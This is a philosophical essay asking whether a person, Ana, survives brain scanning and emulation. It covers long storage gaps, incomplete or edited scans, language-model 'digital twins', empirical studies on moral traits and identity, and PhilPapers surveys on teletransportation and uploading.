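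Other replies to Parfit also have problems. Lewis hoped his theory of overlapping people would make caring about R equivalent to caring about identity. Suppose the machines run two emulations of Ana and soon delete one. On Lewis's theory, two people shared her body before the scan, and one of them is now dead even though someone continuous with her is alive. Lewis conceded that before the scan she could reasonably want only that there be such a person, not that she herself be that person. In the master's thesis *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, Brown (2024) resists Parfit by adopting the closest-continuer theory and concludes that uploading could be both survivable and desirable. This theory can let Ana survive as a single emulation, but if two emulations are equally close to her, neither is Ana, and Brown would have to explain why a second success should be a disaster.

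Weir's conclusion needs a qualification, because he counts theories based on physical continuity as reductionist too. If reductionism makes survival matter less, it does so even for animalists and those who think we are brains, and on their theories the scan kills Ana. The reduced value therefore applies as much to waking up tomorrow as to uploading. Weir's argument gives a reductionist no reason to prefer a spaceship to a scan, since both offer survival of the same modest kind. It does weaken the case made by someone who presents death as the greatest of evils and then offers an escape by redefining survival, because the redefinition changes what is being offered. Weir would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles than leave behind digital replicas that aren't him.

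### Ana, her sister and a stranger

Ana's reasons concern what will happen to her, and how much she has lost depends on whether the Moderate Claim is true of a relation that runs through a scan. If she also wants someone to finish her work and look after her daughter, the emulation can do that whether or not it is Ana, provided its buyer allows it.

The puzzle about anticipation doesn't arise for Ana's sister, because she isn't anticipating anyone's experiences. She loves a particular woman. Parfit says that we value other people's character, their commitments and our relations with them, not the continued existence of a particular brain. He would say that she can welcome the emulation about as warmly as she would have welcomed Ana home. Weir objects that he wants his friends and family themselves to be happy, not just people like them. The emulation is more than a lookalike, since its memories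 of the sisters' quarrels come from the quarrels themselves, but it may never have taken part in them.

Susan Wolf, replying to Parfit in 1986, argued that we can't learn whom to care about from any theory of what persons consist in. She thought we should ask what kind of concern makes for good lives, and that we live better if we care about whole persons than if we care in proportion to psychological links. A father who loved his baby in proportion to those links would have little reason to save for the adult she will become, who will remember nothing of her first year. Wolf's argument supports loyalty to people through great changes, but the sister can't use it to decide whether the emulation is the person she should be loyal to. She could reasonably grieve for Ana and still take the emulation into her family, as people grieve for a friend and look after the friend's child.

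A stranger has no such tie to Ana or the emulation. If the emulation is conscious, its pain is equally bad whether it is Ana or a new person, so he has the same reason to want its owner to treat it well. Identity could still affect what he thinks he owes it. Suppose he can pay to run either Ana's scan or an invented mind that would be just as happy. If he cares only about the amount of happiness, he has no reason to prefer either. If he thinks the machines took something from Ana that somebody ought to give back, he should run her scan, unless he is convinced that the resulting person would have no more connection to Ana than the invented mind would.

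## Does a long gap between the scan and the first run matter?

Suppose nobody opens Ana's file for a million years, and one emulation then runs just as in the base case. It would wake up with no sense of the delay, because the last thing it remembers is the sedative.

Anyone who thinks that Ana wakes up in the computer has to say where she was during the gap. She could have spent the million years as the file. But if the machines kept ten backups, she would have been in ten places, and saying that she was the information rather than any particular drive is a return to the pattern view. The more natural answer is that she stopped existing and later started again, but many philosophers have doubted that anything can do that.

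### Stopping and starting

Locke held that "one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence". Reid went further and held that identity requires uninterrupted existence. He argued that a thing that ended and came back would have existed after it ceased to exist, which he thought a plain contradiction. But it is a contradiction only if "ceased" means "ceased for good". A man who stops smoking in March and starts again in June has smoked after he stopped, and that is not a contradiction.

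Zimmerman (1999), in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, separates two readings of Locke's principle. On the first, nothing can have two earliest moments. This is trivially true, and Ana doesn't violate it, because her earliest moment was long before the scan. On the second, nothing can stop existing and later exist again, which isn't obvious. Locke expected the dead to rise after centuries, so he had reason not to apply the second reading to persons.

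The repairer's watch is the usual example of a gap, and London Bridge is a larger one. In the late 1960s workers took it down, numbered the granite blocks, shipped them to Arizona and rebuilt them around a new concrete frame. Some people would say there was no bridge while the blocks were at sea, and others that the bridge crossed the Atlantic in pieces. Because both descriptions fit, such examples can't prove that a thing can stop existing and then exist again. They do suggest that an interruption matters little if the parts last through it, since the blocks could have sat in a warehouse for a century without changing anyone's view. None of Ana's parts carried over to the simulation, so someone who thinks she returned has to say what else did.

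### The burnt manuscript

In *The possibility of resurrection* (1978), the animalist Peter van Inwagen imagines a monastery that claims to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. The monks admit that Arians burned it in 457, but they say that God miraculously recreated it in 458. Van Inwagen thinks that not even God could do this. God could make a perfect copy, but Augustine's hand would never have touched it. Even if God put every original atom back in its place, the ink would be there because of God, not Augustine. Van Inwagen compares this to a father who knocks over his daughter's house of blocks and rebuilds it with every block in its old place. The father could not truthfully say that it is the house she made that morning.

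Van Inwagen applies the same reasoning to people. The atoms in a living body are where they are because of the processes that make up its life. If somebody burns the body and God reassembles the atoms, God's action explains their arrangement, and the causal chain "has been irrevocably broken". The manuscript was gone for only a year, and the length of the gap plays no part in the objection. Van Inwagen allows that a man could die and live again if the processes of life restarted in his corpse before it had decayed too far, since his earlier life would still largely account for the position of its atoms. So he might accept that Ana would wake up if the machines had kept her whole body undamaged for a million years and then revived it. By the same reasoning, she would not have survived the slicing of her brain even if the emulation had started a minute later.

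In a postscript written in 1997, van Inwagen was less sure how God would have to raise the dead, but he was still inclined to think that God must preserve some remnant of each person. An archived scan seems to be the wrong kind of remnant, because it is a machine-made description of Ana and contains no part of her. Zimmerman, explaining van Inwagen's theory, says that a process that runs through a teleporter's memory banks or a blueprint in God's mind is not a single continuing life, even if it preserves the body's structure.

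The philosopher of religion John Hick was more willing to accept a replica as the same person. In his first story, a man vanishes in America and at the same moment an exact replica of him, with all his memories, appears in India. Hick thought the man's friends would sensibly decide that he was the same person. In the second, the man dies in America, leaving a body behind, and the replica still appears in India. In the third, the replica appears in another world, among other resurrected people. Hick argued that if we accept the first replica as the man, we have no good reason to reject the last. The stories are persuasive partly because there is only ever one replica, and Hick agreed that if there were two, neither would be the man. Unlike Ana's story, they also don't explain how the man's last state produced the replica.

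### What the file has to do

Those who think Ana survived can agree with van Inwagen that causes matter but deny that the causal chain broke, because the file preserved the effects of her last state during the gap. If she had decided that afternoon to forgive her sister, the emulation would have woken up a million years later ready to forgive her.

No drive lasts a million years, so the archive would have to keep copying Ana's file to new hardware. If it did so every ten years, it would make 100,000 copies, each from the one before. Suppose each copying damages some bits at random and nothing repairs them. For 99% of the file to be intact at the end, the chance of damage to any given bit would have to be below about one in ten million each time. An archive that compares duplicates can do far better, because it catches errors before they add up. But the repairs have to come from another copy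 of Ana's file, because a guess, like the AI's guess about the birthday party, wouldn't depend on her.

The machinery that reads the file matters too. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for well over a thousand years, yet the inscriptions still held what the scribes had written. Similarly, the contents of a file in a forgotten format would still depend on Ana, though whoever wanted to run it would have to work out which symbols stood for which connections. The danger is that the machine could fill in so much that the result would hardly depend on the file. To check, someone could load a different person's scan. If a different person woke up, the files would be determining the result, but if a woman like Ana woke up whatever scan was loaded, the machine would be making her up.

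Even a perfect chain of this kind wouldn't satisfy van Inwagen. In a good facsimile of Augustine's manuscript, every stroke is there because Augustine put it there, but nobody considers the facsimile the original. Ana's defenders need an example in which dependence through a record is enough, and computers provide one. When a laptop hibernates, it writes the contents of its working memory to disk and cuts the power. When someone switches it on a month later, it returns to the same half-typed sentence. Engineers can also pause a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, copy its state to different hardware and resume it there, and its users will say their session has continued.

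Someone who thinks Ana was a physical object will compare her to the manuscript, or perhaps to the laptop, while Locke's followers will compare her to the session. They already disagreed in this way about the base case, and the million-year gap doesn't strengthen either position.

### Streams of consciousness

Galen Strawson has argued that a self, in the sense of an inner subject of experience, lasts only as long as an unbroken stretch of experience. On that view, the self Ana was on her last evening ended when the sedative took effect, just as earlier selves had ended whenever she fell into dreamless sleep. The length of time her scan spent in the archive therefore makes no difference. Most people who hear this will conclude that this kind of self is not what they hope will survive.

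Barry Dainton, in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008), also ties persons to streams of consciousness but tries to account for sleep. He says a person persists through the capacity for consciousness, which a sleeper keeps. Roughly, a capacity for experience at ten o'clock and another at eleven belong to one person if they would have contributed to a single unbroken stream had they been active in between. This account doesn't favour neurons over silicon, so someone like Dave, whose brain was gradually replaced by chips, could remain capable of experience throughout.

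In Ana's case, however, nothing had the capacity for her experiences after the slicing until a computer loaded the file. One could reply that the file had this capacity all along, since it needed only a computer, as a sleeper needs only an alarm clock. But a sleeper already has a working brain, whereas the file contains only information. Engineers would have to supply everything else, just as a factory would have to build a steam engine from its plans before the engine could pull a train.

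A harder case for Dainton is an archive that keeps each file loaded in a computer with the clock stopped. One tick would start the experiences, so the file is quite like a person asleep. It would be strange if the file had the capacity for experience in a paused machine but lost it when somebody moved it to a shelf. Ana still wouldn't survive on Dainton's view, because her capacity had already lapsed between the slicing and the loading. The machines would have had to start the emulation before they stopped her brain, and then join the two into one stream.

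Weber doesn't require a continuous stream. His selective optimism accepts gradual replacement but not scanning and copying, because he thinks a person survives only as long as her "mental hardware" does, the physical thing that supports her mental life. He takes this premise from the Narrow version of the psychological theory, which he considers the closest thing to a standard view, and adds that some versions of animalism also support it.

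Weber mentions the gap only in passing, saying that scanning differs from replacing all the neurons at once mainly in leaving a larger gap in space and time. He thinks both are fatal, so on his account Ana would not have survived even if the emulation had started the instant the scan finished.

Conversely, suppose the machines had replaced Ana's neurons with chips over several weeks, then switched off the chip brain and left it on a dry shelf for a million years. The same brain would be there at the end, and Weber would have no obvious reason to deny that Ana woke up when someone switched it on. He doesn't claim to have proved that copying is fatal, but says he would choose gradual replacement.

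### Patients whose brains fall silent

Surgery provides evidence on part of this question, because some patients go through a gap in detectable brain activity. To repair the arch of the aorta, from which the arteries to the head branch off, surgeons sometimes have to stop the circulation completely. They first cool the patient, often to about 18°C, until an electroencephalogram (EEG) detects no electrical activity in the brain, and then stop the blood for perhaps half an hour. Most patients who wake up afterwards still remember their lives, and their families recognise them as the same people.

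The operation is dangerous. Lars Svensson and his colleagues reported in 1993 on 656 patients, of whom about 7% had strokes and about 10% died soon afterwards. Strokes became more common once circulation had stopped for 40 minutes, and deaths after 65. In 1999 David Reich and his colleagues found that patients whose circulation had stopped for 25 minutes or more tended to do worse on tests of memory and fine movement. But these are the effects of depriving the brain of oxygen. If memory and character had depended on continuous electrical activity, stopping that activity would have erased them in every patient.

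This evidence counts against anyone who thinks that an unbroken stream of activity is needed for a person to survive, provided that they agree that the patient who wakes up is the one who went to sleep. It also supports an assumption behind scanning, that memories are stored in the brain's structure and can last while nothing runs. (An EEG can miss faint or deep activity, so it doesn't show that every neuron has stopped.)

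For Ana the evidence is less encouraging. The patient's own brain is there throughout the surgery, and it isn't fully idle, since at 15°C it still needs about a sixth of its usual oxygen. When the surgeons warm it up, the same cells start firing again. Olson, McMahan and Weber can all say that the patient survives, for reasons that don't extend to Ana. The surgery shows that a person can survive when her brain stops firing, but Ana would have to survive the loss of her brain.

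Chalmers compares reviving a frozen brain to waking someone from a long coma, and thinks it natural to say that the original person survives. The comparison is close because coma patients also keep their brains. He also considers delayed uploading, which is Ana's case, and reconstructive uploading, in which a later machine rebuilds someone from records. He says optimists about these cases will think a reconstructed Einstein has in effect woken from a long coma, while pessimists will think that at best a copy of Einstein survives. He doesn't use the coma comparison to argue for either view. He thinks that reconstruction from a brain scan differs from ordinary uploading mainly in the delay, and that most people will therefore take the same attitude to both.

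### An hour or a million years

Chalmers seems right that the delay on its own should change few minds. The traveller to Mars was out of existence for about an hour. Someone who thinks the traveller survived will find it hard to say why a second or third hour would have killed him. The extra hours don't add up like grains of sand in a heap, because another hour in a well-kept archive changes nothing in the file. The length also doesn't matter to someone who thinks any gap is fatal, since on that view the traveller died in the first second.

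Parfit's definition of strong connectedness creates a small difficulty, because it counts the psychological connections that hold over each day, and none hold over a full day in the archive. Read literally, it allows a chain of strong connections from Ana's breakfast to an emulation that woke up the same evening, but not to one that woke up a week later. Counting only the days that somebody lived through would avoid this. Parfit's followers have good reason to make that change, because the connections between Ana before the sedative and the emulation on its first morning are the same however long the file was stored.

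On other theories the delay matters indirectly. Van Inwagen's corpse has to restart before it decays. The Wide version of the Psychological Criterion requires a reliable cause, and a process that is reliable for a week may not be reliable for a million years. Nozick could count nearness in time as part of what makes a later person a close continuer, though that would matter only if Ana had more than one candidate. Zimmerman's model of resurrection needs a rule that the candidate nearest in time is the original person. Under that rule, if the machines ran Ana's file after one million years and again after two million, only the first emulation could be her. Zimmerman admits that he finds such rules implausible.

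On some views, the gap may not matter. If Swinburne is right, Ana's soul could have existed throughout the million years, and the only question is whether it ended up in the computer. On Lewis's view, a person is a series of stages, and the series could have a gap in it and still be one person.

Imagining the case doesn't help us choose among these views. Weber argues that we usually imagine our own survival from the inside, which makes it hard to take seriously the idea that there might be no definite answer. Imagining it this way also leaves out the gap, since from the inside there is only the needle and then waking up. The experience would be the same if the woman who woke up were somebody else.

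### Waking up among strangers

Even if the delay doesn't affect whether Ana survives, it may take away most of what she wanted to survive for. Her sister and daughter have been dead for nearly a million years. If the takeover killed everyone, there may be nobody left who speaks her language, and the animals she knew have probably died out or changed. But these losses aren't evidence that Ana is dead, because a woman frozen whole and thawed after the same delay would face them too, and almost everyone would agree that she had survived.

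A long gap would affect her mind, however. On the first morning, the emulation has all of Ana's intentions, but many of them concern people who no longer exist. It can't write to her sister or see her daughter married. Many of the connections between Ana's intentions and later actions would therefore fail within days, even if the scan were perfect. Bernard Williams thought that we have reason to go on living because of desires that don't depend on assuming we will be alive, such as the desire to finish a book or raise a child. If nearly all of Ana's desires of this kind were about her family, she might survive but see little reason to be glad of it. The emulation would still have her temper and tastes, and people do rebuild their lives after losing everyone they knew, but they usually have other people to turn to, and the emulation might not.

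Her sister loses more from the delay. If the sister escaped the machines, an emulation started the following week could have come home to her, but one started a million years later can't. If the machines scanned her too, her file may be in the same archive, and the delay need not harm either of them. Somebody could start both emulations on the same morning, and the sisters could finish the quarrel that the scan interrupted. That would depend on the archive's owner, who might want only one human specimen or might never run either emulation.

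## How much can be missing, compressed or edited?

A long wait doesn't affect Ana if her file stays intact, but the file may have been faulty from the start. Machines scanning a whole population in a hurry could fail to record some of what made her think as she did. They could also keep only a small model that answers questions in her voice, because a full emulation was too expensive. Or they could scan her perfectly and then change what she cares about, because a buyer wanted someone more obliging.

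Some loss is clearly compatible with survival. Ana had forgotten most of her childhood before she was scanned, and a concussion that erased a month of her memories wouldn't have killed her. The hard cases fall between losses like these and a file with nothing of hers in it, which would not be Ana.

### From Parfit to Greta Garbo

Parfit approaches such cases through three series of imaginary operations, which he calls spectra. The Psychological Spectrum revises Williams's story about the torturer. A surgeon has wired many switches to Parfit's brain. Each one removes a few memories, adds a few apparent memories of being Napoleon, or makes his character slightly more like Napoleon's. After two switches he is more bad-tempered and no longer minds seeing people killed. After all of them, none of his own psychology is left. No single switch makes enough difference to end his life, so it seems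 that he survives them all, and that the man who wakes up with apparent memories of being Napoleon is Parfit with delusions.

The Physical Spectrum is a series of imagined cases in which surgeons replace a growing share of a person's cells with exact duplicates. The person seems to survive even when the surgeons replace every cell, because their psychology never changes.

The Combined Spectrum rules out the view that either the same brain or the same psychology is enough for survival, which is compatible with both earlier results. The surgeons now replace Parfit's cells with cells that are not duplicates, following a record of Greta Garbo at thirty. After a small operation, the patient has a few of her memories and has started to enjoy acting. Near the far end, the patient is like Garbo in almost every way but keeps a few of Parfit's habits. In the last case, the surgeons destroy Parfit and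 build a replica of Garbo, and nobody could think the replica is him.

So Parfit doesn't survive every operation in the series. Either there is a sharp line, where a few more cells and one more small change of mind make the difference between life and death, or in some of the middle cases it is neither true nor false that he survives. Parfit thinks a sharp line could have turned out to be real. If surgeons had found that brain damage left a mind untouched up to some critical point and then replaced it completely, that would have been evidence for something like a soul. Doctors instead see memory and character fail piece by piece. Without souls, it is hard to say what could put a line in one place rather than another. Asking the patients wouldn't help, because the first one to deny being Parfit might be wrong.

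A third suggestion is that the patient in the middle is partly Parfit. Williams thought we can't make sense of this when we imagine the patient in pain. Somebody drifting in and out of consciousness may be only partly in agony, but if a man is fully in agony, it is hard to see how he could be partly me. Parfit's own view avoids this problem. He thinks that psychological connections are what matter, and that they come in degrees even though identity doesn't. On his view, there is an answer to how much of Parfit's psychology the middle patient has, even though there is no answer to whether the patient is Parfit.

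We could also choose a cutoff for survival, as we might decide that ten grains of sand make a heap and nine don't. Parfit doesn't object, but he points out that a line chosen this way can't matter. It would be irrational to think that a case on one side is as good as ordinary survival and its neighbour on the other is as bad as death.

Ana's case is simpler in one respect, because she no longer has a living brain. The Psychological Spectrum is persuasive largely because the same living brain is there at every stage. If the machines load a file that has no psychological connections to her, the person who wakes up is a stranger. So anyone who thinks she can survive as an emulation through psychological connections must accept that she would not survive if enough of the file were wrong.

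### A hundred connections

Suppose that an ordinary person keeps 100 direct connections, such as memories, intentions and traits, from one day to the next. Three faulty scans preserve 90, 50 and 10 of Ana's connections. Each scan leads to a single emulation, and the connections have the right kind of cause. The table compares Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness, which is at least half the usual daily number, with a view on which survival comes in degrees and a view on which whether she survives has no answer in the middle cases.

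| Connections kept | At least half | Survival by degrees | No answer in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | The emulation is Ana | Ana survives to a degree of nine-tenths | The emulation is Ana |
| 50 | The emulation is Ana, but with 49 it would not be | Ana survives to a degree of one half | It is neither true nor false that the emulation is Ana |
| 10 | The emulation is someone else | Ana survives to a degree of one-tenth | The emulation is someone else who has a little of Ana's psychology |

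It isn't credible that Ana would survive with 50 connections but not with 49, and Parfit didn't claim that anything special happens at 50. Cerullo's theory of branching also sets its threshold at half, so it has the same problem.

Under the threshold, whether Ana survives also depends on how fast the losses happen. Suppose the scan is perfect, but the machines replace half of the emulation's connections, chosen at random, on each of its first three days. On average, 50 of Ana's original connections are left after the first day, 25 after the second and about 12 after the third. Each day's emulation has 50 connections to the one before, which makes an unbroken chain of strong connectedness, so the woman on the third day counts as Ana. If the scan itself had kept only those 12 connections, the resulting woman would not have counted as Ana.

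Chalmers accepts something like this. He thinks it reasonable to say that a person whose mind acquires a wholly different architecture survives if the change happens one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at each stage. Children grow into old people through gradual change too. But on this view, a buyer who wanted a docile servant could turn Ana into one gradually over a week, and she would still count as having survived.

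Parfit would say that keeping the chain unbroken doesn't protect everything she cares about. Suppose he learned that the day after tomorrow he would remember only what happened tomorrow. His memory would still be continuous, because each day's memories would overlap with the next day's, yet most of us would be dismayed at losing every memory of our lives. He concludes that direct connections matter as well as the chains, and he knows of no argument that either matters more than the other.

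He also rejects the idea that keeping nine-tenths of the usual connections would be about nine-tenths as good as ordinary survival, because it ignores which connections remain. Suppose hypnosis rid him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to his earlier self, but better off. In another example, he imagines that only socialism and Wagner give his life meaning, and that he is about to fuse with a conservative who hates Wagner. The result would be a "tone-deaf floating voter", which for him might be nearly as bad as death. On this view, Ana can't tell from the number 90 how much she has lost. If the missing ten are street names and old telephone numbers, she has lost very little, but they could include everything she feels about her daughter.

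### What a scan might miss

Nobody can yet say which of Ana's psychological connections a given scan would preserve, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain stores memories. The leading theory is that it stores them in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. But memories might also depend on how readily each neuron fires, on chemical changes inside the cell, or on the insulation around nerve fibres, and the same memory could be stored in several of these ways at once.

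Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists about this in *What are memories made of*. Between August and October 2024 they emailed researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory and people who had presented at a large computational neuroscience conference, and paid them to answer 28 questions. They received 312 responses, 33 from the memory specialists. They asked respondents to imagine that chemicals and cold had preserved an animal's brain under ideal conditions, keeping its structure but stopping all its activity.

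The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The survey also asked how likely it was that an emulation would reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour if it were built from the preserved structure and recordings of brain activity from other members of the species. The median answer was 40%, or 62% if scientists had also recorded that animal's own brain cell activity beforehand. Ana's machines recorded her neurons at work, so the higher figure fits her case better.

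On whether memories could be decoded, the answers clustered around 75% and around 10%, so the median of 41% isn't really the view of a typical neuroscientist. About 70% agreed that lasting memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. Yet most thought that reading out a memory from a static brain would require identifying at least some individual molecules, which a wiring diagram leaves out.

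Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, and two of the three authors work for organisations involved in preserving brains. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for preservation probably wasn't why people replied. Some respondents described their own answers as wild speculation. The survey is good evidence that the question is open, but much weaker evidence about the answer.

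Practitioners of biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of later revival, are more confident. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) questioned 22 of them for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. Seventeen said that if samples of the preserved brain showed traceable wiring, they would be more than 95% confident that it still held most long-term memories and whatever is critical to personal identity. Four said that no measurement of this kind would convince them. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people in the field are likely to be optimists.

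Nobody knows how much of its wiring a brain can lose. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still responded to the same orientations as before. If memories are that robust, a scan with many small errors might lose very little. An error that affects every cell could be much worse. If the scan recorded all the wiring but not how readily each neuron fires, all of the emulation's memories might fail to work properly, rather than one in ten being lost.

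The machines would have to fill in whatever the scan missed. The natural way is to use measurements of other people, as in the survey's 40% scenario. Ana's emulation would then be more like the average person wherever her record was incomplete, even if nobody intended this. This is a Psychological Spectrum with an ordinary stranger in place of Napoleon.

### Models built from what people say

The simplest way to keep something of Ana requires no scan. A language model could read her letters, messages and medical notes and answer as she would have. Researchers already build such models, often called digital twins, of living people and test them by asking the model and the person the same questions.

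The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then told a language model to imitate each person from the transcript. Because people don't answer surveys consistently, the researchers asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later. Published comparisons usually divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency, so a score of 1.0 means that the model predicts a person's answers as well as she repeats them (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). The study became known for a score of about 0.85 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites that figure.

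A rewritten version of the study, using a 2026 model, compares the model's accuracy with simple baselines. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The model matched the participants' answers 72.8% of the time when it had both the interview and a set of survey answers. Giving the most common answer to every question would have matched 59.3%, and a model that knew only facts such as age, sex and politics matched 60.4%. The interviews and surveys therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the 59.3% baseline and the participants' own consistency. They didn't help at all in games played for real money, where the simulated players still chose the highest-earning option more often than the real people did.

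Later tests show how hard it is to capture one person rather than people in general. In 2025 Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a data set of 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions, 88 of which researchers hold back for testing. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used this data and found that a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, gave exactly the right answer about 57% of the time when it had a person's whole survey history, and about 62% when that history was reorganised around the kind of question. These percentages aren't comparable with those in Park's study, which used different questions. Evidence on compression is mixed. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarising interview transcripts barely reduced accuracy in one case, while in Twin-2K-500 a summary of the person did worse than the full record.

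*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person would, and warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual's personality. Many of the models gave answers close to the population average, which produces small errors for most people and large ones for unusual people. GPT-4, an old model by then, was the most convincing exception, but its success was limited.

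Chalmers suggests that a superintelligent AI could reconstruct much of a person from brain images, genetic data, videos, writings and the testimony of friends. He argues that because human minds share a common structure, the AI might be able to work out a good deal from limited information. That seems right for many general features, such as Ana's accent or her temper. It is less plausible for a particular afternoon that she never mentioned to anyone, because many different afternoons would fit the same records, and more intelligence can't make up for the missing evidence. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about decayed brains by comparing them with Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read because too little of it survives.

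Even a model that predicted every answer Ana would give needn't contain her mind. Her sister could often tell what Ana would order, whom she would vote for and which jokes would annoy her. If her sister became perfect at this, we wouldn't think that Ana's mind was now in her sister's head. Her sister would be relying on facts about Ana, and might have to work out from them what Ana would have known at once. In Park's study, a single language model produced the answers for all 1,052 people, and only the text it received differed from person to person.

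A psychological theorist can object that the interview preserves too few of Ana's connections. It does depend on her experiences, since she experienced the wedding and then talked about it. If she said that it rained, the model can say so too. But like the model trained on her diary, it would have to make up whatever she never mentioned. At best, the interview preserves thin versions of a few of Ana's hundred connections, and a model that imitates her well can hide how few there are. A coarse model may also have no experiences at all, in which case nobody would have the memories.

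### Changing what she cares about

Suppose that the scan is perfect, and that the machines edit the file before anyone runs it. They leave Ana's memories alone but remove her honesty and her love for her daughter. If her values make up ten of her hundred connections, she easily meets the threshold for survival. The true loss would be larger, because many of her intentions depend on her values. She won't carry out the plans she made for her daughter, for example, if she no longer loves her. Even so, more than half of her connections could easily remain.

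Most people would find this edit more disturbing than a large loss of memory. Across five experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that people treat moral traits as the most essential part of someone's identity. Memory came next, especially emotional and autobiographical memory, and perception and basic thinking mattered least. People judged a man who remembered nothing from before an accident, but otherwise thought and acted as he always had, to be less of a new person than one who had lost his honesty or empathy. Strohminger and Nichols later studied patients whose minds really had changed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, patients could lose a great deal and still seem like themselves to others, but losing their moral faculties could make them unrecognisable. If Ana's sister reacts the same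 way, she might find an amnesiac emulation with all of Ana's kindness more like Ana than a ruthless one with perfect recall.

The philosopher Kevin Tobia showed that the direction of a change matters too. He adapted the story of Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character is said to have changed for the worse after an iron rod went through his head. Some readers got a version in which Phineas deteriorated, and others got one in which he improved by the same amount. Both groups rated their agreement with two characters, one of whom thinks that Phineas has changed in some ways but is still the same person. *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports that the change for the worse is what makes people doubt whether he is the same man.

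This is a problem for anyone who uses such judgments as evidence for a theory of identity. A kind man and a cruel man have the same psychological connections to each other whichever of them came first. If identity depended only on the number of these connections, reversing the story would make no difference. Parfit's account of partial survival suggests a possible explanation. He said that the value of our relation to a later person depends both on how connected we are and on whether we like the kind of person they are. Tobia's readers were asked about identity, but they may have answered partly about value.

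One of Parfit's examples raises the same suspicion. A young Russian socialist, who will inherit large estates, plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he asks his wife to promise to hold him to the plan. In middle age he changes his mind, and she feels that he can't release her from a promise she made to the young man. In LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*, Tobia asks whether we sympathise with her because he has changed so much or because he has become a worse person. To find out, he wrote a version in which the young man starts out opposing socialism. Parfit never claimed that the young and the old Russian were literally two people.

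Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom made a more basic objection in 2018, that these studies confuse being the same person with being similar. We say that a friend is a different person since his divorce without thinking that the old friend has died. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* sets out to answer this objection. Tobia designed his question about Art to exclude the loose sense of "different person", but it is hard to be sure that every reader distinguishes the two senses.

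Even perfectly worded surveys wouldn't settle whether the edited woman is Ana. The people in these stories each have one living body throughout, so the answers don't show what anyone would say about a program. If Olson is right, Phineas was the same animal before and after the accident, whatever most people think. If Parfit is right, the question is sometimes empty. Surveys may then be a good guide to how people use the words "same person", but Ana wants to know how much of what she cares about will be left, and she can learn that only from the details of the edit.

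Parfit suggested a way of talking that might suit the edited woman. After a great change of character or ideals, we can say "it was not I who did that, but an earlier self". He meant this as a figure of speech, like dividing a country's history into Medieval and Tudor England. He warned that it works only where there is a sharp break between one self and the next, and that connections can weaken without one. An edit to a file is a very sharp break, so the emulation could truthfully say, without feeling anything, that its earlier self had loved her daughter.

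It may also matter when the machines make the edit. In Parfit's version of Williams's argument, the surgeon flips his switches while the prisoner is awake and in too much pain to notice any change. It is hard to believe that one person begins the ordeal and another finishes it. If a buyer rewrote Ana's values while her emulation was running and in pain, the edit would likewise seem to happen to her. But if the machines changed the stored file instead, the unedited and edited women would never share a moment of experience. Someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken stream of experience might say that Ana lives through the edit only if it happens while the emulation is running. Yet the two edits could produce women who were exactly alike, apart from what they remembered of the pain.

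## How confident can anyone be, and what do people say when asked?

Nobody has a decisive argument about whether Ana survives, so it helps to know what people who have thought about such cases believe. PhilPapers, an online database of philosophical writing, has twice surveyed professional philosophers about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter. Respondents could accept or lean towards "survival" or "death", or give another answer, such as that there is no fact of the matter.

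### What philosophers say

In 2009, 931 philosophers took part in a survey. Chalmers, one of the organisers, reports that 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% accepted or leaned towards death. A later comparison by the organisers puts survival at 36%. The answers depended heavily on which theory of personal identity people held.

| View of personal identity | Share of all respondents | Said survival | Said death |
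|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

Most of these answers fit the theories. The 22% with a psychological view who said death may hold something like Parfit's Narrow version, which requires the original brain. The 12% with a biological view who said survival are harder to explain, since a machine that destroys an organism and builds another seems to kill the first. Perhaps they used "survival" in Parfit's weaker sense, to mean that the trip is about as good as staying alive. The three groups account for only about 29 of the 38 percentage points for survival, so roughly a quarter of those who thought the traveller survives held none of these theories.

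The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with a much wider group, inviting 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it. This time they also asked about mind uploading, which they described as a brain replaced by a digital emulation. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures:

| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |
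| Mind uploading | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |

The apparent shift in opinion against surviving the teletransporter after 2009 came mostly from a change in who answered. When PhilPapers compared the 2009 survey with the later one, using similar departments and counting only people who endorsed a single answer, survival stayed at 36% and death rose from 31% to 34%.

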